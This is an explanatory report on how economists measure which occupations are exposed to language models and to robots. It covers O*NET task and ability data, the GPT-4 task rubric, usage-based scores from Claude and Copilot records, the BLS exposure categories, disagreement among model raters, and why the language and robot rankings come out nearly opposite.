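# Language, Vision and Robot Exposure: Why Measures of Which Jobs AI Can Reach Disagree

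## What an exposure score is and how one is built

An exposure score is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work a technology could do or help with. Economists compute these scores for hundreds of occupations at a time. The OECD, the International Monetary Fund and the World Economic Forum are among the bodies that rely on them, according to Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) in *Who Counts as Exposed?*. An occupation's score depends heavily on the technology. Of the 22 broad families into which US statisticians sort occupations, construction and extraction, which includes roofers, electricians and miners, is the most exposed to robots and the least exposed to language models, the systems that read and write text and code. Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026) report both results in *How exposed is work to robotics?*, and both are based on the same government database of what jobs require.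 The difference must therefore come from the technologies, the way researchers score them, or both.

### Occupations, tasks and abilities

In these studies, an occupation is a type of job, such as paralegal or school bus driver, rather than a post at a particular firm. Nearly all US indices take their descriptions of occupations from O\*NET, a database that the Department of Labor sponsors. Its August 2026 release has data from workers or occupational experts for 912 occupations, according to O\*NET's *What's New?* (2026). Exposure indices mostly use O\*NET's data on tasks and abilities.

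A task is a specific duty that belongs to one occupation. O\*NET's *Task Statements* file lists 18,838 tasks, about 20 for each occupation. A task counts as core if at least 67% of the workers asked call it relevant to their job and its average importance rating is at least 3 out of 5. All other tasks are supplemental.

An ability is a lasting trait of the person who does the work, such as stamina or written comprehension. Tasks differ from one occupation to the next, but O\*NET's *Abilities* file rates 910 occupations on the same 52 abilities. O\*NET classes 21 of them as cognitive, 9 as physical (strength, endurance, balance), 10 as psychomotor (the control of objects) and 12 as sensory.

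Each ability has two ratings in each occupation. Importance, from 1 to 5, is how much the ability matters to the job. Level, from 0 to 7, is how much of it the job demands. O\*NET OnLine's *Scales, Ratings, and Standardized Scores* gives the example of speaking, a skill rated in the same two ways. Speaking is important for both lawyers and paralegals, but lawyers need a higher level of it because they argue before judges and juries. On a version of the level scale that runs from 0 to 100, lawyers score 70 and paralegals 54.

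Relying on one database has drawbacks. A rating is an average over a whole occupation, so it can be badly wrong for a given workplace. Agreement between two indices is also weaker evidence than it seems when both use the same database. Yu (2026) makes this point in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* about two of the best-known AI indices, which use different methods but both draw on O\*NET.

### Three choices behind every index

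To build an index from this database, a researcher has to choose which technology to score, whether to score it against tasks or abilities, and who judges the match.

An exposure score should specify both the technology it covers and the date of that technology. In August 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) combined five published indices into four broad categories of exposure. Three of the five rest on judgements of what AI could do, and BLS warns on its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* page that these three assume AI no better than that of mid-2023. Sartor and colleagues instead scored robots for the capabilities that current research aims to deliver, whether or not any machine has them yet. Comparing an older language score with their robot score therefore means comparing systems that office workers already had in 2023 with robots that engineers still hope to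 build.

The choice between tasks and abilities changes what the judge has to decide. In a task-based measure, the judge considers one task at a time. For language models, the judge usually decides whether the model could cut the time the task takes by at least half with no loss of quality. Judging tasks separately matters because a single job contains very different ones. Massenkoff and McCrory, in their work for the AI company Anthropic, give the example that AI can grade homework but not manage a classroom.

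In an ability-based measure, the judge decides how closely a machine capability relates to a human ability, such as robotic grasping to finger dexterity, without considering any job. O\*NET's ratings of how much each occupation needs that ability then link the judgement to occupations. This method takes far fewer judgements. Sartor and colleagues had 832 pairs to score, each of 16 robot capabilities against each of the 52 abilities, while a task-based index covers almost 19,000 tasks. But relatedness is a looser criterion than doing a task in half the time, because a machine's capabilities may relate closely to manual dexterity even if it can't hang a door.

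Researchers have assessed exposure in several ways. Felten, Raj and Seamans surveyed crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to build their ability-based index, AIOE (AI Occupational Exposure). Eloundou and colleagues used human experts and, separately, OpenAI's model GPT-4 to build their 2023 task-based index, which became the standard one for language models. Webb used the text of patents. Two more recent teams measured observed exposure, which is based on records of AI use rather than opinion. Massenkoff and McCrory matched tasks to what people do with Anthropic's model Claude, and Tomlinson and colleagues did much the same with Microsoft's Copilot.

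Each of these ways of judging exposure has limits. Patents reflect the robots of past decades, which, as Sartor and colleagues observe, were mostly programmed machines for repetitive factory tasks. Usage records cover one company's customers, so they miss a lawyer who uses AI through a specialised legal service. Opinions, whether from people or from models, can miss what a job involves. Court reporters score 0.96 out of 1 in the GPT-4 ratings. Mouchel and colleagues had seven newer models rate the same tasks using evidence about working conditions, adjusted the results towards records of Claude use, and arrived at 0.21. Court reporters' duties had hardly changed in the meantime, but the change of judge doesn't explain the whole fall, because the new method differed in several ways at once.

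### From judgements to one number

Somebody then has to average the judgements. In a task-based measure each task gets a score, commonly 0, 0.5 or 1, and the occupation's score is a weighted average:

occupation score = sum over all tasks of (weight of the task × score of the task)

The weights add up to 1. Ideally each weight would be the task's share of working time, but O\*NET records how often workers do a task, not how long it takes. Eloundou and colleagues instead gave core and supplemental tasks different weights, and Massenkoff and McCrory had Claude estimate the time. Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, derived shares from workers' answers about frequency. Those shares reflect working time only if all the tasks in an occupation take about equally long each time, which is a strong assumption for a job that includes both answering the phone and pouring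 a foundation.

An ability-based measure weights each ability by its importance and level. Sartor and colleagues divide importance by 5 and level by 7 and multiply the results. In the sample ratings in O\*NET's *Data Dictionary* (2026), eight analysts rated oral comprehension for school bus drivers at 3.25 for importance and 3.38 for level, and written comprehension at 2.75 and 3.00. The weights are 0.31 and 0.24, so a technology's relevance to oral comprehension counts about a third more in a bus driver's score than its relevance to written comprehension.

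The occupation's raw score is the average relatedness of all the abilities, weighted this way. Because the formula divides by the total weight, the score depends on the mix of abilities a job needs, not on how demanding the job is overall. A job that is very demanding both physically and mentally can therefore get a middling score.

Sartor and colleagues then rescale the scores so that the average occupation sits at 0 and one unit equals one standard deviation, a common measure of spread. The rescaled scores are easy to confuse with task-based ones. A task-based score of 0.5 means, roughly, that the technology could reach half of the work, whereas an ability-based score of 0.5 means that the occupation is half a standard deviation above the average. Because the ability-based score is relative, it would stay the same if every robot capability were half as closely related to every ability.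 The BLS categories are also relative, since the bureau converts each index to percentile ranks before combining them.

### Four capabilities

"Language model" and "robot" are loose labels, so it helps to distinguish four capabilities. Drafting a letter to a customer takes language, and spotting a defect in a photograph takes vision. Threading a cable through a wall takes manipulation, the controlled handling of objects. Driving a van through traffic takes the ability to act in a physical environment, where a machine has to sense, decide and move while people around it are also moving.

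The OECD makes similar distinctions in its AI Capability Indicators, which compare AI with human abilities on five-level scales. Language, vision, manipulation and robotic intelligence each have their own scale. When the OECD (2026) mapped these indicators to jobs, it found some occupations most exposed to language and reasoning systems and others more exposed to robotics, machine vision and AI with a physical body.

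Most other indices divide the work less cleanly. Sartor and colleagues list 16 robot capabilities, including grasping and moving over terrain but also visual perception, communication with people and reasoning about tasks. Mouchel and colleagues, who rate language-model exposure, have a separate class for tasks that AI can speed up only if it can interpret images, and they give these tasks half credit. Some vision therefore counts towards robot exposure and some towards language exposure, and the share depends on who drew up the list.

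### A worked example

As an invented example, a technician who installs internet cable in homes has five tasks. Each task scores 1 if the technology could do most of it or halve the time it takes, 0.5 if the technology could do so only with some further development, and 0 if it could not.

| Task | Share of working time | Language score | Robot score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive a van to customers' homes | 30% | 0 | 1 |
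| Thread cable through walls and connect it | 35% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Check customers' photographs for damaged equipment | 5% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Write reports and letters | 20% | 1 | 0 |
| Order parts and schedule visits | 10% | 1 | 0 |
| **Simple average** | | **0.50** | **0.30** |
| **Average weighted by time** | | **0.325** | **0.475** |

Language models reach more of this job than robots do if every task counts equally, but robots reach more if tasks are weighted by the time they take. The ranking changes, even though the judgements about each task stay the same, because desk work makes up three of the five tasks in the table but only 35% of the technician's week.

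The half points also affect the result. If a more optimistic judge gives robots full credit for threading cable, the time-weighted robot score rises to 0.65. If a judge gives no credit, it falls to 0.30, just below the language score, and the order of the two technologies reverses again. Real indices are no less sensitive. Mouchel and colleagues took the GPT-4 ratings of Eloundou and colleagues and varied the credit for tasks that need image understanding or software beyond the language model itself. The number of US workers in occupations that scored above 0.5 was 5.5 million with no credit and 74.1 million with full credit.

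### Why a high score is not a forecast of job loss

Neither of the technician's scores is a prediction about employment. BLS warns that its categories do not forecast jobs, wages or productivity, and do not estimate how likely employers are to adopt AI or how many workers it will replace. It also warns that being in the lowest category does not mean an occupation is safe from later technology.

One reason is that most scores do not separate assistance from automation. Chanoi and Bangert Drowns (2025), in *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks*, call exposure augmentative when AI supplements the worker and automative when AI performs the work. If a language model halves the time a report takes, the task gets the same score whether the technician edits a draft or never sees the report. Massenkoff and McCrory partly separate the two by giving more weight to tasks that people hand over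 to Claude than to tasks on which they work with it. The BLS categories do not separate them.

Exposure scores don't measure adoption. Sartor and colleagues call their index an upper bound because it leaves out cost, safety rules and the limits of today's hardware. They point to the same gap between capability and adoption for language models, which can complete about half of the tasks within their reach at average human quality or better, while only 11% of S&P 500 firms have integrated AI deeply. The robot score of 1 for driving the van likewise doesn't account for what a self-driving van costs or where the law allows it to drive.

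Even where an employer adopts the technology, the hours saved may go into other work. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, describes a lawyer who no longer spends hours on routine documents and has more time to understand the client's aims and test a strategy. Gans argues that the service then improves. If software took over the technician's reports and letters, it would free a fifth of the week. The firm could employ fewer technicians or send the same ones to more homes, and if installation became cheaper, more households might order it. An exposure score contains no information about demand, so it cannot show which of these will happen.

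Tasks also depend on one another, but all five of the indices that BLS combined average them as if they were independent. A self-driving van would still have to carry the technician to the house to connect the cable, so automating 30% of the technician's working time would not mean 30% fewer technicians.

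## Scoring jobs against language models, task by task

Most scores of language exposure go back to one set of instructions for raters. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) wrote these instructions for *GPTs are GPTs*, to sort the 19,265 tasks then in O\*NET by whether a language model could save a lot of time on them. The rater imagines a worker of average skill who has a laptop, the software the task already involves and OpenAI's best model, but no other physical tools. The model reads and writes only text, takes in about 2,000 words and knows nothing about the past year.

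A task gets the label E1 if the model alone could at least halve the time it takes, with a result that the recipient would find just as good. Translating, summarising a report and writing code usually qualify. The label is E2 if the model alone could not do this but one can easily imagine software built around it that could, such as a tool that searches a company's files or suggests replies to a customer-service agent. Tasks that need image capabilities are labelled E3, which Eloundou and colleagues merge with E2 in their results, and all other tasks are E0.

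They acknowledge that the 50% threshold is somewhat arbitrary. They chose a fairly high one because they guessed that the time saved in practice would be smaller than their estimates. When they labelled tasks themselves, the tasks that met the threshold were mostly those where a model could do the core of the work.

GPT-4 rated every task together with its occupation. The human raters were the researchers and people who had reviewed the output of OpenAI's models, and they mostly rated 2,087 broader work activities that occupations can share. One of these activities, executing financial transactions, belongs both to casino cashiers, who cash cheques at a counter, and to online merchants, who do everything on a computer. A single label can't be right for both, and the raters mostly didn't know which occupations an activity came from.

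### Three ways to count the same labels

Eloundou and colleagues turn the labels into three scores for each occupation. Alpha counts only the E1 tasks, beta also counts each E2 task at half weight, and gamma (zeta in the 2023 paper) counts both kinds in full.

Survey researchers, who design and run questionnaires, are among the most exposed occupations. Human raters gave them an alpha of 75.0% and a beta of 84.4%. The 9.4-point difference is half the E2 share, so the E2 share is 18.8% and gamma is 93.8%. An occupation with 16 tasks would get these scores if 12 were E1, three were E2 and one was E0.

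| Score | What it counts | Survey researchers (human raters) | Average occupation (human raters) | Average occupation (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | E1 | 75.0% | 14% | 14% |
| Beta | E1 + half of E2 | 84.4% | 30% | 34% |
| Gamma | E1 + E2 | 93.8% | 46% | 55% |

The weight on E2 makes little difference to the score for survey researchers, because most of their tasks are already exposed to the model alone. But for the average occupation, gamma, which counts E2 in full, is more than three times alpha, which counts only E1. By the human ratings, 3% of US workers are in occupations where more than half of the tasks are exposed under alpha, and up to 49% are in occupations where at least half are exposed under gamma. Mouchel and colleagues regard the weight as a judgement about what an index is for, which more evidence about AI cannot settle.

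Evidence can settle which tasks belong in E2, and the answer has changed since 2023. The original examples of E2 include summarising long documents and looking up recent facts, which ordinary chatbots now do without extra software. Mouchel and colleagues rewrote the rubric for a 2026 system that browses the web and works in standard office programs. In 2023, GPT-4 put 41.4% of tasks in E2 or E3. The seven newer models put 12% to 24% there, and six of them rated more tasks E1 than GPT-4 had.

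### Why physical work scores zero

In one of the rubric's worked examples, inspectors adjust, clean or repair products to correct defects. The correct label is E0 because the model has no body and more than half of the task requires hands. Tasks that require a lot of contact with people, such as in-person demonstrations, are also E0.

These zeros follow from the definition of the technology. A physical task scores zero whether a robot could do it easily or not at all, so a low language score contains no information about robots. Eloundou and colleagues list 34 occupations in which neither the human raters nor GPT-4 found any exposed task. The list includes dishwashers, stonemasons and motorcycle mechanics. It also includes pile-driver operators, who have the highest robot exposure of the 774 occupations that Sartor and colleagues scored.

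Many manual jobs include some paperwork, which keeps the averages for job families above zero. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, averaged the 2023 scores over the occupations in each family. Construction and extraction had the lowest average, at 0.069, and computer and mathematical occupations had the highest, at 0.741.

A count of tasks can still mislead within a family. Barbers score fairly high on exposure, which Eloundou and colleagues attribute to not weighting tasks by importance. Without weights, taking a booking can count as much toward the score as cutting hair.

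### Observed exposure

Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic, who published their observed-exposure score in March 2026, built it in four steps:

1. They match work-related conversations with Claude to O\*NET tasks, along with requests that other software sends to Claude. A task needs at least 100 matches, or about 0.0025% of the traffic.
2. They discard every task that the 2023 ratings put in E0.
3. They give each remaining task a weight between 0.5 and 1. The weight is 0.5 if people only work on the task with Claude's help, and it approaches 1 as the share of automated use rises. Requests from other software count as automated.
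4. They average the weights over all the tasks in an occupation, according to the time each task takes. Tasks that failed either of the first two steps count as zero.

Suppose that a task has 1,000 recorded uses. Software sent 400 of them, and in another 200 a person handed the whole task to Claude. Those 600 uses count as automated, so the automated share is 60% and the task's weight is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. If the task takes up a tenth of the working week, it adds 8 percentage points to the occupation's score. A million uses in the same proportions would add the same 8 points, because volume doesn't affect the score once a task has passed the minimum. Observed exposure therefore measures how widely use has spread across a job's tasks, and reflects little of how heavily people use the model.

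Computer programmers have the highest score, 75%, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry keyers score 67%. Thirty percent of workers are in occupations that score zero, including cooks, bartenders, lifeguards and dishwashers.

Even in computer and mathematical occupations, which as a group are among the most exposed, Anthropic puts theoretical coverage at 94% of tasks but observed coverage at only 33%. The 94% is not comparable with the 0.741 above, because Frank and colleagues weighted all occupations equally, whereas Anthropic weighted tasks by time and occupations by employment. Part of the gap between theoretical and observed coverage comes from the formula. If computing staff used Claude on every task but always worked alongside it, observed coverage would be only 50%.

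Some of the gap reflects tasks that few people use Claude for. For example, the 2023 ratings class authorising drug refills as E1, but Anthropic has not seen Claude do it. The model may not be good enough at such a task, or the law, the pharmacy's software or the need for a human check may prevent its use. Pharmacies may also use another company's product. The usage data do not show which of these explanations apply.

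Observed exposure also cannot correct the rubric where it is too pessimistic, because the second step removes any task that the 2023 raters thought was out of reach. Little is lost in practice, since these tasks account for only 3% of Claude use, but removing them means that the theoretical and observed scores agree partly because of how the observed score is built. Yu, who worked with a hybrid of theoretical ratings and platform activity, warns that such a score cannot serve as independent evidence of adoption.

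### Microsoft's measure and the physical tasks

In *Working with AI* (2025), Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft build a usage score that doesn't depend on the 2023 ratings. They match conversations with Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, to O\*NET's intermediate work activities, which are general enough for many occupations to share. An activity counts if it accounts for at least 0.05% of all activity in the conversations. The score also reflects how often Copilot completes the activity successfully and how often Copilot covers at least a moderate share of the work.

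The researchers calculate this score twice, once for what the user wants to achieve and once for what the AI does. A mechanic who asks how to replace a brake pad wants to repair a vehicle, but Copilot only explains the procedure. The repair counts towards the user-goal score and the explanation towards the AI-action score. The published score is the average of the two.

This is a problem for activities that include both physical and non-physical tasks, because a text-based system can perform only the non-physical ones. The researchers used a GPT-5-based classifier, checked against human annotators, to label each task as physical or not. They then excluded physical tasks from the weights for AI actions but kept them in the weights for user goals. Physical work can therefore receive some credit when a chatbot helps the person doing it, whereas under the 2023 rubric it receives none unless the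 help halves the time.

Because occupations share activities, Copilot use by workers in one occupation can raise another occupation's score. BLS notes that neither Microsoft's measure nor Anthropic's directly shows whether workers in a particular occupation used AI.

The physical labels can also be used to check the other indices. Microsoft classifies about 42% of tasks as physical. Mouchel and colleagues compared these labels with the 2023 GPT-4 scores and found that 79% of the physical tasks scored 0.10 or less. In a random pair of one physical and one non-physical task, the non-physical task has the higher GPT-4 score about 82% of the time, counting ties as half. For the various versions of their own index, the figure is 87% to 92%. Language scores therefore largely separate physical work from the rest, where "physical" is defined outside the rubric.

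### The four BLS categories

BLS sorts 831 occupations into four categories of exposure (low, moderate, high and very high). It draws on the three indices above, the ability-based AIOE, and an index by Eisfeldt, Schubert, Taska and Zhang, who had GPT-3.5 Turbo apply the rubric of Eloundou and colleagues.

BLS uses percentile ranks for each index, so an occupation with a rank of 0.80 scores higher than 80% of the occupations in that index. Eloundou and colleagues publish six scores per occupation (alpha, beta and gamma from each set of raters), and BLS took the median of the six ranks. It then calculated two numbers for each occupation, the median rank in the three theoretical indices and the median rank in the two based on use. A clustering algorithm grouped occupations with similar pairs of numbers into the four categories. Some indices don't cover every occupation, so BLS estimated 211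 of the 4,155 ranks from the other indices and the occupation's job family.

The five sources overlap, so using all of them is less of a safeguard than it appears. Two of the three theoretical indices use the same rubric. The third, which is based on abilities, sets the median only when its rank falls between the other two. Anthropic's score also discards tasks based on the 2023 ratings, so three of the five sources draw on the work of Eloundou and colleagues.

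Percentile ranks also make the bottom of the scale uninformative. Every occupation with no observed Claude use ranks zero in Anthropic's index, whether it fell just short of the minimum or far below it.

BLS notes that most of its sources deal explicitly with language models and leave out image and video generation. None of them scores exposure to robots. So a "low AI exposure" label on a construction job mainly means that chatbots can do little of the work.

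### What workers accept

All the scores so far estimate what a model can do from a task's description or from records of use. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) instead had models attempt the tasks and asked people with relevant work experience to judge the results.

They first had GPT-4 screen the tasks in O\*NET and kept those where a language model might save at least 10% of the time, a much lower bar than the 50% in the rubric. For 6,648 of these tasks, they collected 12,078 realistic examples, such as a particular letter to write. Five models from a pool of 41 answered each example. The workers then rated the answers from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would see them. A score of 7 or more means the manager could use the answer without edits.

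Overall, 60% of the answers reached a 7. About half were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. Acceptance ranged fairly narrowly across job families, from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair. It was much higher in construction and extraction (68.4%) than in computer and mathematical occupations (55.6%).

That seems to contradict every other language ranking, but these percentages cover only tasks that passed the screen. Sartor and colleagues therefore multiplied the acceptance rate by the share of each family's tasks that had passed. The result is an estimate of how much of all the family's work, physical tasks included, language models complete acceptably:

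| Job family | Tasks that pass the screen | Answers workers accept | All tasks completed acceptably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | about 18% | 68.4% | 12% |
| Legal | 85% | 49.8% | 42% |
| Computer and mathematical | about 94% | 55.6% | 52% |

(The two approximate figures are the last column divided by the one before it.) Construction now ranks lowest and computing highest. Sartor and colleagues conclude that the spread comes almost entirely from the share of tasks a model can attempt, which varies by a factor of five across the families. The acceptance rates narrow the gap between construction and computing. If workers had accepted 60% of the answers in both, the result would have been about 11% for construction and 56% for computing.

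The quality of the models' answers does affect the ranking of legal work. Legal work comes second in the language version of the ability-based index but only tenth of the 22 job families here, because workers accepted fewer of the answers to legal tasks than to tasks in any other family.

The same arithmetic can be used to estimate roughly what better language models would change. Mertens and colleagues found that the best models of late 2025 produced acceptable answers about 70% of the time. They project 88% to 97% for most tasks by 2030 if progress continues at the same pace, which they treat as a fast scenario. Even if workers accepted every answer, construction would rise only from 12% to about 18%, while computing would rise from 52% to about 94%, so progress in text alone would widen the gap between the two families.

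An important weakness of this evidence is that the workers tested only the acceptance rate, which hardly differs between families. The share that produces nearly all of the spread comes from GPT-4's assessment of task descriptions. The tests were also simpler than real work, since each prompt contained all the information the model needed and answers were limited to 700 words. Some tasks were only partly text, so an acceptable answer may have covered only the written part of a job such as planning a repair.

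### What changes with the rater

The scores depend heavily on one model's labels, and the original study gave reason to doubt that another model would produce the same ones. GPT-4 and the human raters agreed on whether a task was E1 for 81% of tasks. But about 85% of tasks are not E1, so two raters who picked their E1 tasks at random would agree about 75% of the time. The correlation between the two sets of labels was just 0.22. Under beta, they agreed on only 66% of tasks, but the correlation was 0.59. Slightly rewording the instructions also changed about a quarter of GPT-4's labels.

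In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, a 2026 working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), Yin, Vu and Persico gave the same rubric to three newer models. According to *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), these were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. Pairs of models agreed on 57% to 73% of the labels, and average exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51. The choice of rater also affected estimates of AI's effect on the labour market. One county-level estimate went from clearly negative to slightly positive and statistically insignificant.

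Disagreement of this kind could mean that the models rank jobs differently, or that some give higher ratings overall. Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, distinguished between these possibilities. They had nine models rate 44 work activities in each of 25 British occupational groups, and weighted the ratings by how important workers said each activity was in their job. They set the threshold at a 25% time saving.

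The share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 was less than 0.1% with one model as the rater and 38% with another. The models ranked the jobs much more similarly. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and 0 when they are unrelated, was between 0.74 and 0.92 for every pair of models. Repeating the ratings with the same model hardly changed the order, but switching to a newer version from the same company changed the ratings as much as switching to a different company's model. A researcher who updates an index with the latest model may therefore mistake the effect of changing the rater for a change in AI.

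Mouchel and colleagues found much the same with their seven models. In their November 2026 index, 69.0 million US workers are in occupations that score above 0.5 when the models get little more than the task and a description of the occupation. The number drops to 39.0 million when the models also get news, research and data on working conditions and have to reason through the parts of each task. It drops to 30.1 million when the researchers also weight the models to fit records of Claude use. This last version still ranks occupations much as GPT-4 did in 2023, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

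That similarity depends on giving E2 some weight. If only E1 counts, the rank correlation falls to 0.54. Most of the labels that changed had been E2 or E3, where the rater has to guess what future software could do. Rating a roofer's main tasks or the translation of a document requires no such guess.

Occupations in between are therefore the most likely to be misplaced. GPT-4 gave paralegals, market research analysts and general paediatricians almost the same score, at 0.53, 0.50 and 0.48. The new index gives paralegals 0.86, analysts 0.89 and paediatricians 0.05. The index gives more weight to models that assign low scores where people rarely use Claude, so 0.05 may be too low, but the two measures now disagree on whether a paediatrician's exposure is similar to a paralegal's.

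*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* uses a separate rubric for how feasible it is to train AI on a task by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). Scores from three different models correlate at about 0.97 with one another, and all three models rank computing first, office and administrative work second and construction last.

The choice of rater thus affects the level of the scores, and the order of jobs in the middle, far more than the gap between computing and construction. A claim that some percentage of workers is "highly exposed" means little without the name of the model that did the rating and the credit it gave to E2. For this reason, Henseke and colleagues use only percentile ranks in their analysis, as BLS does in its categories.

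Ranks don't protect against a mistake that all the models make. Henseke and colleagues point out that comparing raters, however many, cannot reveal a bias they all share. Such a bias would be hardest to notice in manual work. Mouchel and colleagues gave their models news and research that cover AI in offices far better than AI in physical work, and they advise reading a low score for physical work as a lack of documented uses, not as proof that the work is safe from change.

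## Scoring jobs by abilities, and why the language and robot rankings come out opposite

A rubric for language models scores physical tasks as zero, regardless of what robots can do. Ability-based measures have no such rule, so researchers can use the same procedure to score jobs for exposure to language models and to robots. The two rankings are almost opposite, partly because of differences between the technologies and partly because of the arithmetic both indices share.

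### From ten AI applications to one score

*Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2021) builds AIOE starting from ten applications of AI. The list comes from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that tracked progress in AI. Four applications involve language: reading comprehension, language modelling, translation and speech recognition. Three involve images: recognising them, generating them and answering questions about them. The other three are recognising instrumental music, playing real-time video games and playing abstract strategy games such as chess. None of the ten requires a machine that moves.

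Crowd workers then rated how closely each application relates to each of O\*NET's 52 abilities. The ratings give every pair a relatedness score between 0 and 1, and the ten scores for an ability add up to its total, A. If all ten applications scored 0.5 for an ability, its A would be 5. The occupation's score is an average of these totals:

AIOE = sum over 52 abilities of (A × L × I) ÷ sum over 52 abilities of (L × I)

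L and I are the level and importance of the ability in that occupation, scaled as in the school bus driver example. Static strength has a level of 0 for chief executives, so its weight is 0 and its relatedness to AI has no effect on their score. Finally, Felten and colleagues standardise the scores of 774 occupations, as Sartor and colleagues do.

Dividing by total weight moves surgeons from third place to 387th, just below the average score, and physicists from fourth to 61st. Both jobs rank near the top without it because they draw heavily on many abilities. Felten and colleagues added the division so that jobs wouldn't score higher simply for drawing on more abilities. Surgeons need steady hands and good eyesight as well as judgement, and the physical abilities, which relate weakly to AI, pull their average down.

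Genetic counsellors, financial examiners and actuaries have the highest scores, while dancers and fitness trainers have the lowest. Cognitive abilities account for most of the differences, but not all. They make up 80% of the weight for both accountants and mathematical technicians, yet accountants are at the 99th percentile and mathematical technicians at the 68th. Felten and colleagues attribute the gap to the remaining 20%, which is nearly all sensory for accountants (near vision, for example) but about half physical or psychomotor for the technicians. The two jobs are thus 31 percentile points apart, with a difference of roughly 8% of total weight in physical and psychomotor abilities.

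### The language version

The 2021 formula counts all ten applications equally. After the release of ChatGPT, Felten, Raj and Seamans adapted the formula in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?* (2023). They gave each application a multiplier, 1 for language modelling and 0 for the other nine, and left the rest of the calculation unchanged.

Removing nine of the ten applications, including chess, translation and image recognition, changed the top of the list. Telemarketers took first place, followed by university teachers of English, foreign languages, history and law. Actuaries fell from 3rd to 132nd and accountants from 8th to 128th. But the order across all occupations hardly changed, and the new scores correlate with the old ones at 0.979. This suggests that the index reflects something the ten applications have in common.

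An ability-based score can correct some errors of task-based scores, but it can also introduce its own. Barbers score fairly high on the 2023 task ratings, but in the language version they score -0.54, well below average. Data entry keyers rank 343rd, with a score of 0.17, although Anthropic puts their observed exposure at 67%. The formula doesn't include what keyers do with the abilities their job requires.

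### The same method applied to robots

Sartor and colleagues used AIOE's weighting for their index, ROE (Robotics Occupational Exposure), but changed both the technology being rated and the rater. They had Google's Gemini extract categories of robot capability from 78 academic, industry and standards documents, one document at a time, and then merge the results into 16 capabilities. Four of these are kinds of manipulation, such as grasping and tool use.

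A small open model from OpenAI, GPT-OSS-20B, then rated how closely each capability relates to each ability, from 0 (unrelated) to 4 (strongly related). The researchers told it to assume that the robot has the capability and to ignore cost, reliability and what today's robots can do. The model answered five times in each of four roles, including a robotics engineer and an occupational therapist. The researchers averaged the 20 ratings and divided by 4, so each pair again scores between 0 and 1. An ability's total across all capabilities can therefore reach 16.

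Manual dexterity has a total of 7.00, of which 4 points come from the four manipulation capabilities, which each score 1. Spatial orientation, the ability to know where you are relative to your surroundings, has the highest total, at 11.75, and written expression has the lowest, at 0.31. Oral and written comprehension, the two abilities in the earlier example of school bus drivers, have totals of only 2.07 and 1.06. Drivers' scores depend much more on abilities such as spatial orientation and control precision (7.39), the ability to adjust a vehicle's controls exactly.

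The standardised robot exposure scores run from -2.38 to 2.11 across 774 occupations. Pile-driver operators and sewing machine operators score highest, and the top 20 also includes loggers, heavy-truck drivers, crane operators and airline pilots. Most of the lowest-scoring occupations are university teaching jobs. Foreign language and literature teachers rank third for language exposure but last for robot exposure, and telemarketers rank first for language but third from last for robots.

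### Two nearly opposite rankings

ROE and AIOE each cover 774 occupations, but the lists differ because AIOE uses older occupation codes. Sartor and colleagues compared the 682 occupations whose codes match, restandardised both scores within that group and averaged them by job family. The rank correlation between the two sets of averages across the 22 families is -0.93, where -1 would mean exactly opposite orders.

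| Job family | Robot exposure (ROE) | AI exposure (AIOE) |
|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | 1.12 | -1.33 |
| Farming, fishing and forestry | 1.07 | -0.96 |
| Transportation and material moving | 1.01 | -0.73 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Office and administrative support | -0.69 | 0.69 |
| Computer and mathematical | -1.11 | 1.45 |
| Legal | -1.43 | 1.39 |
| Education and library | -1.45 | 1.02 |

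Healthcare practitioners are the only job family that scores above average on both measures, and only slightly. Scores within the family vary widely. In the language version of AIOE, psychiatrists score 1.37, registered nurses 0.27 and dentists -0.35.

The "computer and mathematical" figures leave out software developers, programmers and the other computing occupations, because US statisticians have renumbered these jobs since the AIOE list was made and they no longer have a match in it. The occupations that remain, such as statistician and actuary, employ only 0.2 million people. Software jobs would probably land in the same part of the table, since programmers score 1.03 in the language version.

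It is also unclear which version of AIOE is in the table. Sartor and colleagues call it the language version in their results but cite the 2021 index in their description of the method, and the scores fit the 2021 index better. In the published language scores, every legal occupation except court reporters is above 1.3 and no computing or mathematical occupation is above 1.25, so the legal family would rank first if the table used them. The two versions are too similar for the choice between them to explain why the language and robot rankings are opposite.

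Robot exposure falls as pay and education rise. When Sartor and colleagues sorted occupations into 20 groups by median wage, average ROE fell from 0.23 in the lowest-paid group to -0.65 in the highest-paid. By required education, it fell from 0.85 to -1.22. By contrast, Felten, Raj and Seamans found in *Generative AI Requires Broad Labor Policy Considerations* (2024) that exposure to language modelling and image generation rises with salary, education and the weight of two creative abilities, originality and category flexibility.

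That creative weight has the steepest relationship with robot exposure, which drops from 1.29 among the least creative occupations to -1.07 among the most creative. This result is less informative than the others because the creative weight is a share of the same ability weights that go into ROE, whereas wages and required education come from outside the formula.

The language and robot rankings also come out opposite for industries, whose scores are averages over the occupations of their workers. Legal services rank first among industries for language exposure and last of 250 for robot exposure. Logging, which ranks first for robot exposure, is among the 20 industries with the lowest AIOE-based scores.

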